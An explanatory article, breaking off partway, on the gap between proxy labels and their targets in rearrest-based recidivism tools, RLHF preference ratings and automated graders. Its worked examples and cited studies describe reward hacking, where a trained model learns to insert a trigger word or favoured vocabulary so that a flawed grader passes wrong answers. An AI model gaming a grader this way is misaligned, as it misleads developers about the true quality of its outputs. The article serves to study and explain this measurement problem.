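# Proxy labels in AI reward data and their gap from what they are meant to measure

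## What is the difference between a label and the thing it is meant to measure?

Machine learning systems learn from labels. A label is what a person or program has recorded about a case, such as that police arrested someone again, a rater preferred an answer, or a piece of code passed its tests. Developers usually want to know something else, such as whether the person committed a new offence, the answer was good, or the code is correct. Those facts are slow or expensive to establish, and sometimes impossible, so developers train on the labels and hope they stay close to the facts.

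COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that the tool's documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". But police sometimes arrest the wrong person, and some crimes lead to no arrest. Chatbot developers show a rater two answers to the same question and record which one the rater picks. A rater in a hurry may pick the answer that reads better even though it contains a mistake. In mathematics, a program compares a model's final answer with an answer key. If it compares the text character by character, it can reject "1/2" because the key has "0.5". This example comes from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

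In these examples, the targets are the new offence, the better answer and the correct solution. A label that stands in for a target is a proxy, and so is a model trained on such labels. Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. Jacobs and Wallach call the target a construct and the choice of what to record its operationalization. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the observed proxy, such as recidivism and re-arrest, respectively. A single target can have several labels. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons now records recidivism through re-arrest and returns to custody, and in 2023 it began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a version based on reconviction, which would change the label but not the target.

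### Validity and reliability

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Their measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which is how consistent repeated measurements are, from validity, which is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

Jacobs and Wallach give an example of low reliability. A New York City teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model that rates teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teaching skill rarely changes that much in a year. Errors like this are at least easy to notice, because they show up when the measurement is repeated.

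A measurement that is consistently wrong causes more trouble than an inconsistent one, because repeating it doesn't reveal the error. If a test suite omits some awkward input, code that fails on that input will pass every time. Human ratings can have the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while other raters take it to mean "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". That rater will give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so a consistency check won't show the developers that they have measured something other than what they intended.

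Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, divides the causes of invalidity into two kinds. An assessment can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as the test suite above does, or its scores can vary with something irrelevant, as when a test of history knowledge also demands advanced reading skills. Messick describes this irrelevant variation as reliable, so repeating the assessment does not remove it. He also insists that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, passing a given test suite may be good evidence that code handles ordinary inputs but poor evidence that it is correct.

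A label can be checked against a gold label, which is a more careful measurement of the target on some of the cases, but the gold label may also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that set out the idea of construct validity, imagine checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. It is not clear why that rating should be trusted over the drawing test. They conclude that in some situations the criterion, here the psychiatrists' ratings, is no more valid than the test.

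Disagreement between two measurements does not show which one is wrong. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* against critics who reject language-model assessments of search results merely because they differ from human ones. Agreement can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but this would not show that the scores are valid, because all the tools share that weakness. A proxy can still end up more valid than the criterion that first justified it, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with the thermometer. People first trusted it because it roughly matched their sense of touch, and later trusted it over touch because its readings were more repeatable and fitted a physical theory.

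### Systematic and random error

The two ideas fit into one equation:

label = target + systematic error + random error

Random error varies without pattern from one measurement to the next and lowers reliability, while systematic error follows some feature of the case or the measuring procedure and lowers validity. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*) apply this distinction to LLM judges, language models that score other models' outputs. They find that researchers have mostly tested whether such judges are consistent and paid much less attention to whether they measure the right thing.

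Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. If a ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings approaches a person's true height. But Jacobs and Wallach report that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men by more, so the average of many such self-reports is still too high.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split the error in human labels into parts that come from the item, the annotator and the occasion. Fatigue and distraction cause errors of the last kind, which average out over repeated labelling. An annotator without medical knowledge who marks a true claim about vitamin D as false will probably do so again next week, so reducing that error requires different annotators. An ambiguous item can mislead all the annotators, in which case adding more of them doesn't reduce the error.

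Errors in pass/fail labels are either false passes, which accept wrong outputs, or false fails, which reject correct ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on what the question or output contains. The distinction matters a great deal once a model trains on the label, because the model can make systematic errors more or less likely by changing what its outputs contain. With random errors, changing the content has no effect on their probability unless it changes whether the output is correct.

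Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Label A starts from the true verdict and flips it at random 20% of the time. On average it passes 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the truth on 80. Label B passes all 50 right answers, but also passes 10 wrong ones because they have some feature, perhaps a confident opening phrase. It agrees with the truth on 90, so B looks like the better label if agreement is the only evidence.

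Now let training change the model so that it puts the feature in every answer and is still right half the time.

| | Label A: random flips | Label B: passes anything with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Passes before training | 50 | 60 |
| Agreement with the truth before | 80 | 90 |
| Passes after training | 50 | 100 |
| Agreement with the truth after | 80 | 50 |

Label B has become useless even though B itself has not changed. The figure of 90 was correct for an audit sample, a fixed set of cases used to check a proxy, but the trained model no longer produces answers like the ones in that sample. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in a way that does not serve the target, and the model in this example need not intend to do it. Egashira and colleagues built a real version, a grader that passed any output containing a chosen word, and their models learned to include that word.

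Some systematic errors cannot spread like this. A false pass is exploitable, in Gupta and Joshi's sense, only if the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is about test suites whose false passes persist task by task. A missing test on one task is a systematic error, but it does not give the model a phrase that works on every other task.

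### The proxy gap

The example suggests a way to put a number on the problem. Call the model in training a policy, that is, a rule for producing outputs, and write it π. The proxy gap is the average proxy score minus the average target score over that policy's outputs:

g(π) = E[proxy] − E[target]

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap this way and suggests also reporting its change from the starting policy π₀, g(π) − g(π₀). This change separates what optimization added from the error already present. With Label B, the gap starts at 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 and ends at 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, a change of 0.40. The same formula applies to a risk score, with people in place of outputs.

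With Label A the gap is zero before and after, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. Ten false passes cancel ten false fails. The cancellation is also an accident of the 50% accuracy. Gupta and Joshi give a general formula for random errors, which for Label A becomes

pass rate = 0.2 + 0.6 × accuracy

If the model improved until 90% of its answers were right, Label A would pass only 74% of them, and the gap would be −0.16. The gap would have moved because the model got better, with no hacking anywhere. A gap near zero is therefore weak evidence of a good label, and a moving gap needs interpretation. (People who know the error rates can sometimes correct for them.)

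The subtraction also needs a common scale. Pass rate and accuracy have one because both are shares of the same answers. With raw scores from a model fitted to preferences, typically only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a developer could add 5 to every score without changing any ranking, and g would rise by 5. Measuring the change from π₀ removes that offset but leaves the units arbitrary, so doubling every score would still distort the result. One solution is to express both sides as win rates against the same set of reference answers.

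Wahi reports a case from a production system in which a prompt edit raised an LLM judge's pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The pass rate and the precision are percentages of different things, so subtracting one from the other would not give a proxy gap. Comparing how they changed still shows that the pass rate can rise without any gain in precision.

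A second reason to report proxy and target separately is that the gap alone cannot show whether quality fell. Suppose again that the pass rate starts at 60% and accuracy at 50%, and the gap grows from 10 to 30 percentage points. The pass rate may have reached 100% while accuracy rose to 70%, which is a real improvement that the pass rate exaggerates. The pass rate may have reached 80% while accuracy stayed at 50%. Or it may have reached 70% while accuracy fell to 40%. Only this last case is overoptimization, where further optimization raises the proxy and lowers the target.

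### How each kind of label enters a system

In criminal justice, labels are used to fit and check risk scores. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' tool, PATTERN, adds up points for items such as age, criminal history and incident reports, then sorts people into four risk levels. Everyone eligible can earn ten days of credit a month towards early release, and people in the two lower levels can earn five more. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), 44.8% of the 40,293 people in its sample of 2019 releases had a rearrest or a return to custody within three years. The review's favourable verdict on PATTERN's accuracy is based on that record, which is a proxy for crime. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) warns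 that a model can look accurate on re-arrests and be quite inaccurate on actual crime. Judges use similar tools before trial to help them choose between release, release with conditions, bail and detention (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

Preference labels are used in a longer process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri and colleagues describe the standard pipeline, in which raters compare pairs of answers and indicate which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and score any answer. Finally, they train the policy, the model that writes the answers. The reward model scores the policy's new answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's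 output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Raters need not see any of the answers from this last stage. The score is a proxy for the rater's choice, which is itself a proxy for the better answer.

An automated grader replaces the reward model. It can be an answer checker, a set of unit tests (short programs that run the code on chosen inputs) or an LLM judge, which often works from a written list of criteria called a rubric. In the method that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy writes several answers to one question and the grader gives each a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four pass, the passing ones receive +1 and the failing ones −1, and training pushes the policy towards the passing answers.

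This arithmetic explains much of the difference between Labels A and B. Under A, a right answer passes 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so right answers still earn a higher reward on average and the policy can keep learning, though from a weaker signal. Under B, once every answer carries the feature, every answer passes. Each reward then equals the group average, so the difference between them is zero and the policy has no signal to learn from, even though half its answers are still wrong.

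The three domains also differ in how the scored party responds. A prisoner may finish a course to lower a risk score, and Coston and colleagues list such strategic behaviour among the threats to a tool's reliability. In AI training, an algorithm adjusts the policy step by step towards a better score, which no algorithm does to a prisoner.

| | Recidivism prediction | Human preference ratings | Automated graders |
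|---|---|---|---|
| What the record holds | A rearrest or return to custody within a set period | A rater's choice between two answers | A pass, a fail or a score |
| What developers want to know | Whether the person committed a new offence | Which answer is better | Whether the output is correct or good |
| Who produces the label | Police and prison authorities | Human raters | A program or an LLM judge |
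| Can anyone check the target? | Rarely; undetected offences leave no record, and reconviction is another proxy | Sometimes, for factual accuracy; much less for contested values | Often, at a cost, through further tests or expert review; less so for open-ended work |
| Does the scored party adapt to the label? | Loosely; people may respond to the score, but nothing trains them on the label | Yes, by way of the reward model | Yes, directly, throughout training |

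## What does a rearrest record say about reoffending?

Researchers have only police, court and prison records of the crimes that released prisoners go on to commit, and an offence has to pass through several steps before it appears in those records.

### From an offence to a label

An offence usually leads to an arrest only if someone reports it to the police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which draws on a national survey of crime victims, estimates that police were told of 73% of robberies, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. A drug sale has no victim with a reason to call the police, so whether it appears in the records depends mostly on where police look.

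Police then have to identify the offender and make an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that police make arrests less often when the offender is a stranger to the victim, for every type of violent crime in the study. Victims and witnesses may also refuse to cooperate, sometimes because they fear retaliation.

The steps described so far only leave offences out of the record, but an arrest can also add one that the person did not commit. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of all arrests, even for the most serious crimes, and they could not identify such cases in their own data. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, criticise the definition of recidivism used in the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS because it counts people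 whose charges prosecutors later dropped. Leaving those people out would not fully solve the problem, since some of them did commit the offence.

The written record introduces further errors. Greene and colleagues describe police who, under pressure to meet targets, choose not to believe complainants, log several incidents as one crime or record an incident as less serious than it was. Under an FBI counting rule, a shop robbery in which the clerk dies counts only as a homicide. In a plea bargain, prosecutors may also charge someone with a lesser crime than the one that led to the arrest. These errors matter most for a tool that tries to predict a particular kind of crime.

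Finally, researchers choose how long to follow each person. Someone who offends a month after the follow-up window closes gets the same label as someone who never offends again. Greene and colleagues cite a study of a violence risk tool in which the recidivism rate was 15% with a window of 3.5 years, 31% with six years and 43% with ten. The window is also easy to apply wrongly. ProPublica's COMPAS data included people without a rearrest only if they had two full years of follow-up, but included people with a rearrest even if they had less, which makes rearrest look more common than it was. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had to adjust for this before using the data in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*.

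### Rearrest, reconviction and return to prison

Any recidivism measure needs a starting event, a measure of failure and a follow-up period, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism* (2018). Developers define these three elements very differently. Greene and colleagues report that the developer of MnSTARR, a tool for Minnesota prisoners, chose reconviction as the measure of failure. For RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) counts new crimes that sent the person back to prison to serve a sentence.

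| Tool or study | What counts as recidivism | Window |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's study of COMPAS | A new arrest, leaving out minor offences and ordinance violations | 2 years |
| MnSTARR | A new conviction | 4 years |
| RisCanvi | A new crime followed by a return to prison to serve a sentence | 5 years |

The recidivism rate depends heavily on which event counts as recidivism, even for the same people over the same period. Of the prisoners whom 34 US states released in 2012, police arrested 71% within five years, while 46% returned to prison in that time, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021).

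Reconviction excludes many wrongful arrests because a court has looked at the evidence. But it also excludes real offences that prosecutors could not prove or chose not to pursue, and Greene and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 2% of crimes in the UK reach sentencing. Return to prison can overcount reoffending, because people can be sent back for breaking the conditions of their release without committing a new crime. The Council on Criminal Justice's *New National Recidivism Report* points out that a fall in return-to-prison rates could mean that people are behaving better, or that police and parole agencies have changed how they respond. None of these labels is best for every purpose, and using a stricter one mostly means fewer false positives and more false negatives.

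### Arrest rates for violent crime in 16 states

Researchers who worry about bias in arrest data often count only arrests for violent crime, which many regard as the fairest label. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by comparing how often police arrest Black and White people who commit violent offences. They used incident reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. These states submitted all their crime data through the same reporting system. The researchers kept the roughly 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. More than three-quarters were simple assaults.

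| Offence | Incidents with a White offender that led to arrest | Incidents with a Black offender that led to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested in every category of crime. The difference was large for robbery and assault and small for murder and rape.

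Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from where the incidents took place. Police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Within each area, Black and White offenders were arrested at similar rates. But 89% of offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% in the Nashville area, so pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a White offender. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures. Police there made arrests in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, and the city had 36% of the state's incidents with a Black offender and 2% of those with a White offender.

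Jurisdiction explains only part of the racial gap. For simple assault, the gap averages 6 points within states, compared with about 13 points overall. It is usually smaller still within a single police agency, but it doesn't disappear. Fogliato and colleagues tried to account for the rest with a regression that included the victim's injuries, any weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. The estimated effect of the offender's race was close to zero for assaults and larger for robbery. It also varied depending on which incidents they included, and it reversed for some offences with Black victims. They conclude that such a model cannot support causal claims about race.

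They offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents with a long experience of overpolicing may be less willing to help the police. The FBI data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some agencies may also leave out incidents that end without an arrest when they submit their data. Their arrest rates would look high however their officers acted, so some of the variation between places may reflect differences in reporting.

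All the rates in the table are probably too high for crime in general, and Fogliato and colleagues call them likely upper bounds. An arrest rate divides arrests by offences, and the FBI data include only offences that police knew about. Requiring a recorded race also excludes cases where nobody could describe the offender. When the researchers dropped every restriction except the choice of states, the overall rate was 58% for murder, 50% for both kinds of assault, and 24% for robbery and rape.

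Combining these rates with the victim survey gives a rough idea of how much is missing. If 24% of rapes reach the police and 24% of those lead to an arrest, then about 6% of rapes end in an arrest. The same calculation gives about 18% for robbery and 20% for simple assault. (The two sources cover different years, places and definitions, so these are only orders of magnitude.)

A risk tool trained on such data will reproduce the differences. Fogliato and colleagues expect a tool trained on rearrests in Tennessee to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people more common in Memphis. They also expect tools to underestimate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit aggravated assault, because police make so few arrests for rape. Most tools also use prior arrests to predict future ones, so their inputs have the same problem as the label.

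### Drug and traffic offences, and the case for violent arrest

For drug and traffic offences, the evidence points the other way. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the US but 29% of drug arrests. The comparison is imperfect because drug arrests include arrests for selling. They also report that Black and White people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate.

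Some studies have measured offending more directly. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes a Seattle study that used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that police arrested Black people for drug delivery at higher rates than White people because police resources were concentrated in certain areas. Another study used mobile phone movement to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

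These findings are compatible with the ones on violent crime. A robbery investigation normally starts with a call from a victim, whereas police find most drug offences by looking for them. The same neighbourhood can therefore have too many drug arrests and too few robbery arrests relative to the offences people commit there. The direction of the error in a rearrest label depends on which crimes it includes, and COMPAS's definition includes any misdemeanor or felony.

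Violent arrest is probably the least racially biased of the available labels. The racial mix of offenders in victim surveys roughly matches the mix among people arrested for violent crimes, and police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a serious assault than for possession of marijuana. Fogliato and colleagues accept that this suggests Black and White offenders are, on average, similarly likely to be arrested. They object that the chance of arrest can still differ greatly between cities, offences and victims, and a risk tool has to score individuals. Violent arrest is therefore a poor way to compare someone in Memphis with someone in Nashville. Violent rearrests are also relatively rare, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note, so developers have less data to train on.

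### Equal offending, unequal rearrest

Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of committing one new offence. The first lives where arrest follows 20% of offences, and the second where it follows 60%. Ignoring wrongful arrests,

chance of rearrest = chance of an offence × chance of arrest if there is one

The chance of rearrest is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% for the first person and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% for the second. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the second person as three times as risky as the first, although both behave the same way. The proxy gap is −40 percentage points in the first area and −20 in the second.

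The missed offences would do less harm if police missed the same share of them everywhere. With a 40% chance of arrest in every area, both people would have a 20% risk of rearrest. That would still greatly underestimate their risk of reoffending, but the tool would at least treat them alike.

Researchers also can't calculate the chance of reoffending from the rearrest rate alone. A rearrest rate of 10% could come from a 50% chance of offending and a 20% chance of arrest for each person who offends, or from 25% and 40%. If police also wrongly arrest 2% of the people who commit no offence, the rate in the first case rises from 10% to 11%. Crime surveys can narrow the range of plausible answers, but they provide little information about any particular person.

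A rearrest record is fairly good at identifying persistent offenders but much worse at showing whether someone committed a single offence. If someone commits five offences, each with an independent 20% chance of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the area with the 60% arrest rate, it is 99%. The first area still looks safer than it is, but the gap between the two areas' rearrest rates falls from a factor of 3 to about 1.5.

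### When better predictions of arrest are worse predictions of offending

Developers usually assume that giving a model more information cannot hurt, because it can ignore whatever is useless. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that this can fail when a model trains on a proxy. Let Y be offending and Y′ rearrest. A simple model uses features X, such as age and past arrests, and a fuller model adds a feature Z, such as neighbourhood:

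simple = E[Y′ | X]

full = E[Y′ | X, Z]

Their theorem concerns people with the same X. If the full model's predictions have zero or negative covariance with offending among such people, the simple model predicts offending at least as well, measured by mean squared error. The simple model does strictly better if adding Z changes the predictions at all.

The algebra in their proof comes down to one line:

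error of full − error of simple = E[Var(full | X)] − 2 E[Cov(full, Y | X)]

The variance term is the extra spread that Z gives to the predictions. This spread adds error unless it follows what is being predicted, and the covariance term measures how much it does. If Y and Y′ were the same, the covariance would equal the variance, the right-hand side would be negative, and the extra feature would help. The line also shows that the full model does worse whenever the average covariance is less than half the average variance. The theorem's condition is therefore stricter than necessary, and Z can do harm even if it is weakly correlated with offending in the right direction.

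In the previous example, a model given each person's area predicts 10% and 30% for the two people, which is right for rearrest. A model without the area predicts 20% for both. Each person's true chance of offending is 50%, so the average squared error in the predicted risk is (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10 for the first model and 0.3² = 0.09 for the second. Both models estimate offending poorly, but the one with less information is closer.

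The covariance between predictions and offending is hard to judge in practice, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give a simpler condition for cases where the full model's predictions are linear in Z. In those cases, developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with rearrest and negatively correlated with offending, or the reverse. Developers can calculate the correlation with rearrest from their data, but they have to make an assumption about the correlation with offending.

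Among people with the same number of past arrests, those who live where police make arrests for a larger share of offences can be more likely to be rearrested even though they offend less. Suppose two people have three past arrests each, but police make an arrest for 20% of offences in the first person's area and 60% in the second's. Three arrests suggest about 15 offences by the first person and 5 by the second. If people in both areas average 10 offences and everyone's future behaviour moves halfway back to that average, the first person will commit about 12.5 offences and the second about 7.5. Their expected arrests are then 12.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 and 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.5. A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the second person, who offends less.

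Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a population and varied how much neighbourhood affected offending. A model that included neighbourhood always predicted arrest better than one that left it out, but the simpler model predicted offending better only when the effect was small. If people in heavily policed areas really do offend a good deal more, knowing where someone lives helps predict whether they will offend.

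They then turned to 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and number of past arrests, and the fuller one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Both trained on real rearrests. The county had no record of true offending, so the researchers simulated it with a formula based on age, past arrests and an adjustable effect of the district. When they made that effect negative, the simple model was better at telling future offenders from non-offenders. When they made it sufficiently positive, the fuller model was better. The test therefore does not show that this county should leave location out. It shows that the answer depends on a number that the arrest data do not contain. (They also found the simple model better on health data, where medical costs stand in for medical need.)

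Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information generally helps, as developers expect, if a proxy differs from its target only by independent noise. It can cause problems when the proxy's error is systematic.

Local policing still affects a model that leaves out location, because it affects the count of past arrests. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that people call some tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. But in the example above, two people had identical arrest records even though one had committed 15 offences and the other 5.

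### How predictions change the record

Police and judges act on the tool's predictions, and their actions affect what goes into the rearrest record next. The account so far leaves out this effect and treats the label as an imperfect record of something that happens independently of the tool.

Patrols are the best-known example, and *FairSense* (2025) describes how they create a feedback loop. A model predicts crime hotspots from past incidents. If a brief rise in crime or a bad prediction sends more officers to one area, they discover more crime there, which makes the model more likely to predict a hotspot there. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), one commercial program, PredPol, set its parameters from the previous 180 days of crime data. The primer also repeats a comparison with earthquakes, for which a similar model works well because seismographs record them wherever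 they happen.

Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, but the first happens to start with 60% of the patrols. If recorded offences are proportional to patrols, officers will record 60 in the first district and 40 in the second. If the department divides the next month's patrols according to these records, it will send 60% to the first district again, and collecting more data will never correct the imbalance. If it instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the second district's count will drop to zero. Calls from victims weaken this feedback loop because they don't depend on where the patrols are, so the loop should be strongest for offences that nobody reports.

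Simulations have produced different results on whether predictive policing would overpolice minority neighbourhoods. An earlier study by Lum and Isaac, using Oakland data, found that it would. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that feedback concentrated police in certain areas of Baltimore, but it did not find bias specifically against Black neighbourhoods. In the Baltimore simulation, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than conventional hotspot policing, although its bias grew faster in most scenarios. Both studies' results depend on their assumptions about how police discover crime.

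The loop matters for recidivism tools because arrests made on patrol become both the inputs and the labels for individual risk scores. Greene and colleagues warn that combining the two systems could raise recorded crime without any change in actual crime. A similar problem can arise at the level of one person if a parole officer watches people with high scores more closely. The officer will find more of their violations, and the scores will look more accurate than they were.

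Detention has the opposite effect, because it removes outcomes from the record. A judge who detains a defendant before trial will never learn whether that person would have offended if released. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 12 of them, a rate of 20%. If the other 40 would have had the same rate, the whole group's rate is also 20%. If half of them would have been rearrested, it is 32%. The whole group's rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 would have been rearrested, to 52%, if all of them would have been.

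Statisticians call rearrest records selective labels because they show only what happened to people whom judges released. Developers who leave out detained people train the model on a group that judges considered safer than average, perhaps for reasons that are not in the data, such as how someone behaved in court. Counting detained people as "not rearrested" is worse, because it teaches the model that the people judges considered most dangerous are harmless. The problem grows once judges rely on the tool. If they detain everyone with a high score, nobody can find out which of those scores were wrong.

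### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The choice of label also affects the debate over fairness constraints. Critics argue that forcing a risk tool to treat racial groups more equally makes it less accurate, so judges release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics overstate this harm because they measure accuracy against rearrest.

Researchers trained models on the COMPAS data and adjusted them to classify similar shares of Black and non-Black people as high risk, a criterion called demographic parity. Compared with the most accurate model, the one closest to parity was about 31% less accurate for Black people and 5% less accurate for everyone else. If biased policing inflates the rearrest label for Black people, some of the lost accuracy was accuracy at predicting police behaviour, so losing it need not make the tool worse at predicting crime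 and could make it better.

The logic is sound, and in the two-area example a model did get worse at predicting arrest and better at predicting offending. But the argument establishes only that the loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also compared their models' predictions with follow-up data on who "reoffended" within two years. These data come from ProPublica, which defined reoffending as a new arrest, so the check has the same flaw as the original measure. The adjusted model did worse on this check too, with total errors rising from 170 to 252 for Black people and from 151 to 172 for others.

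Whether a fairness constraint brings predictions closer to the truth depends on the direction and size of the error in the label. Demographic parity would be the right correction if the groups offended at equal rates and the whole difference in rearrest came from policing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. The lack of evidence weakens the critics' case, but without reliable data nobody can confirm that parity is the right correction. Parity probably moves predictions in the right direction when the label consists mostly of drug arrests. It may not for robbery, because in the data from the 16 states police missed a larger share of robberies by Black offenders than of robberies by White offenders.

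## What do human preference ratings record?

Rearrest records are incomplete mainly because police never learn of most offences. A rater sees both answers, so the errors in preference data come from the judgement itself. A rater may have no real preference, understand the instructions differently from the developers, be unable to tell which answer is correct, or respond to how an answer looks.

### How raters compare answers

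*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked raters' eye movements, includes a typical comparison. The rater has to decide which of two answers is more helpful to someone who wants interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other says that people have used mayonnaise and mustard, and that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". The rater's gaze lingered on the strange remark about weapons before the rater chose the answer containing it. The label records only the choice, so a developer can't tell whether the rater found the answer useful or just funny.

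The interface limits what raters can record. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. It had no midpoint, so raters had to favour one answer. The public comparison site Arena lets users declare a tie. Most developers then reduce each judgement to a chosen answer and a rejected one, which erases the difference between a strong preference and a slight one. Raters may also receive pages of instructions on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI released such instructions in 2022, but companies normally keep them private, so outsiders can rarely check whether raters followed them.

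Even experts decide quickly. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work by a language model, such as an analysis of a court order. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, although the lawyers could spend up to 20. The researchers had told the model to write at three levels of quality, and the lawyers preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. A lawyer's choice of level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The researchers deliberately kept the levels close together, so both figures would probably be higher for more obvious differences.

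### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, but the training algorithm needs a score for each answer. Most developers convert one into the other with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% probability of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the pairs. If 60% of raters choose response A over response B, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

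The model assumes that each answer has a single score that applies to every rater on every occasion, and that departures from it are random. It also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Lambert notes that real preferences violate these assumptions because they change over time, depend on how the question is framed, have several dimensions, and can be circular when the choice is complex, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

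Very different groups of raters can produce the same score. Suppose again that 60% choose A. All the raters may slightly prefer A. Or a fifth may firmly prefer A while the rest have no opinion and pick at random, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Or 60% may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, in which case a chatbot that always gives answer A will annoy two users in five. Or B may be the better answer, and most raters may have missed a mistake in A. The difference in scores is 0.4 in all four cases, so developers need other evidence to tell them apart.

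### Raters with no settled preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about. When Converse compared answers that the same people gave to political questions months apart, many looked almost random. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference labelling can have the same problem, and they divide responses into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which crowdworkers chatted with language models and scored the models' answers out of 100.

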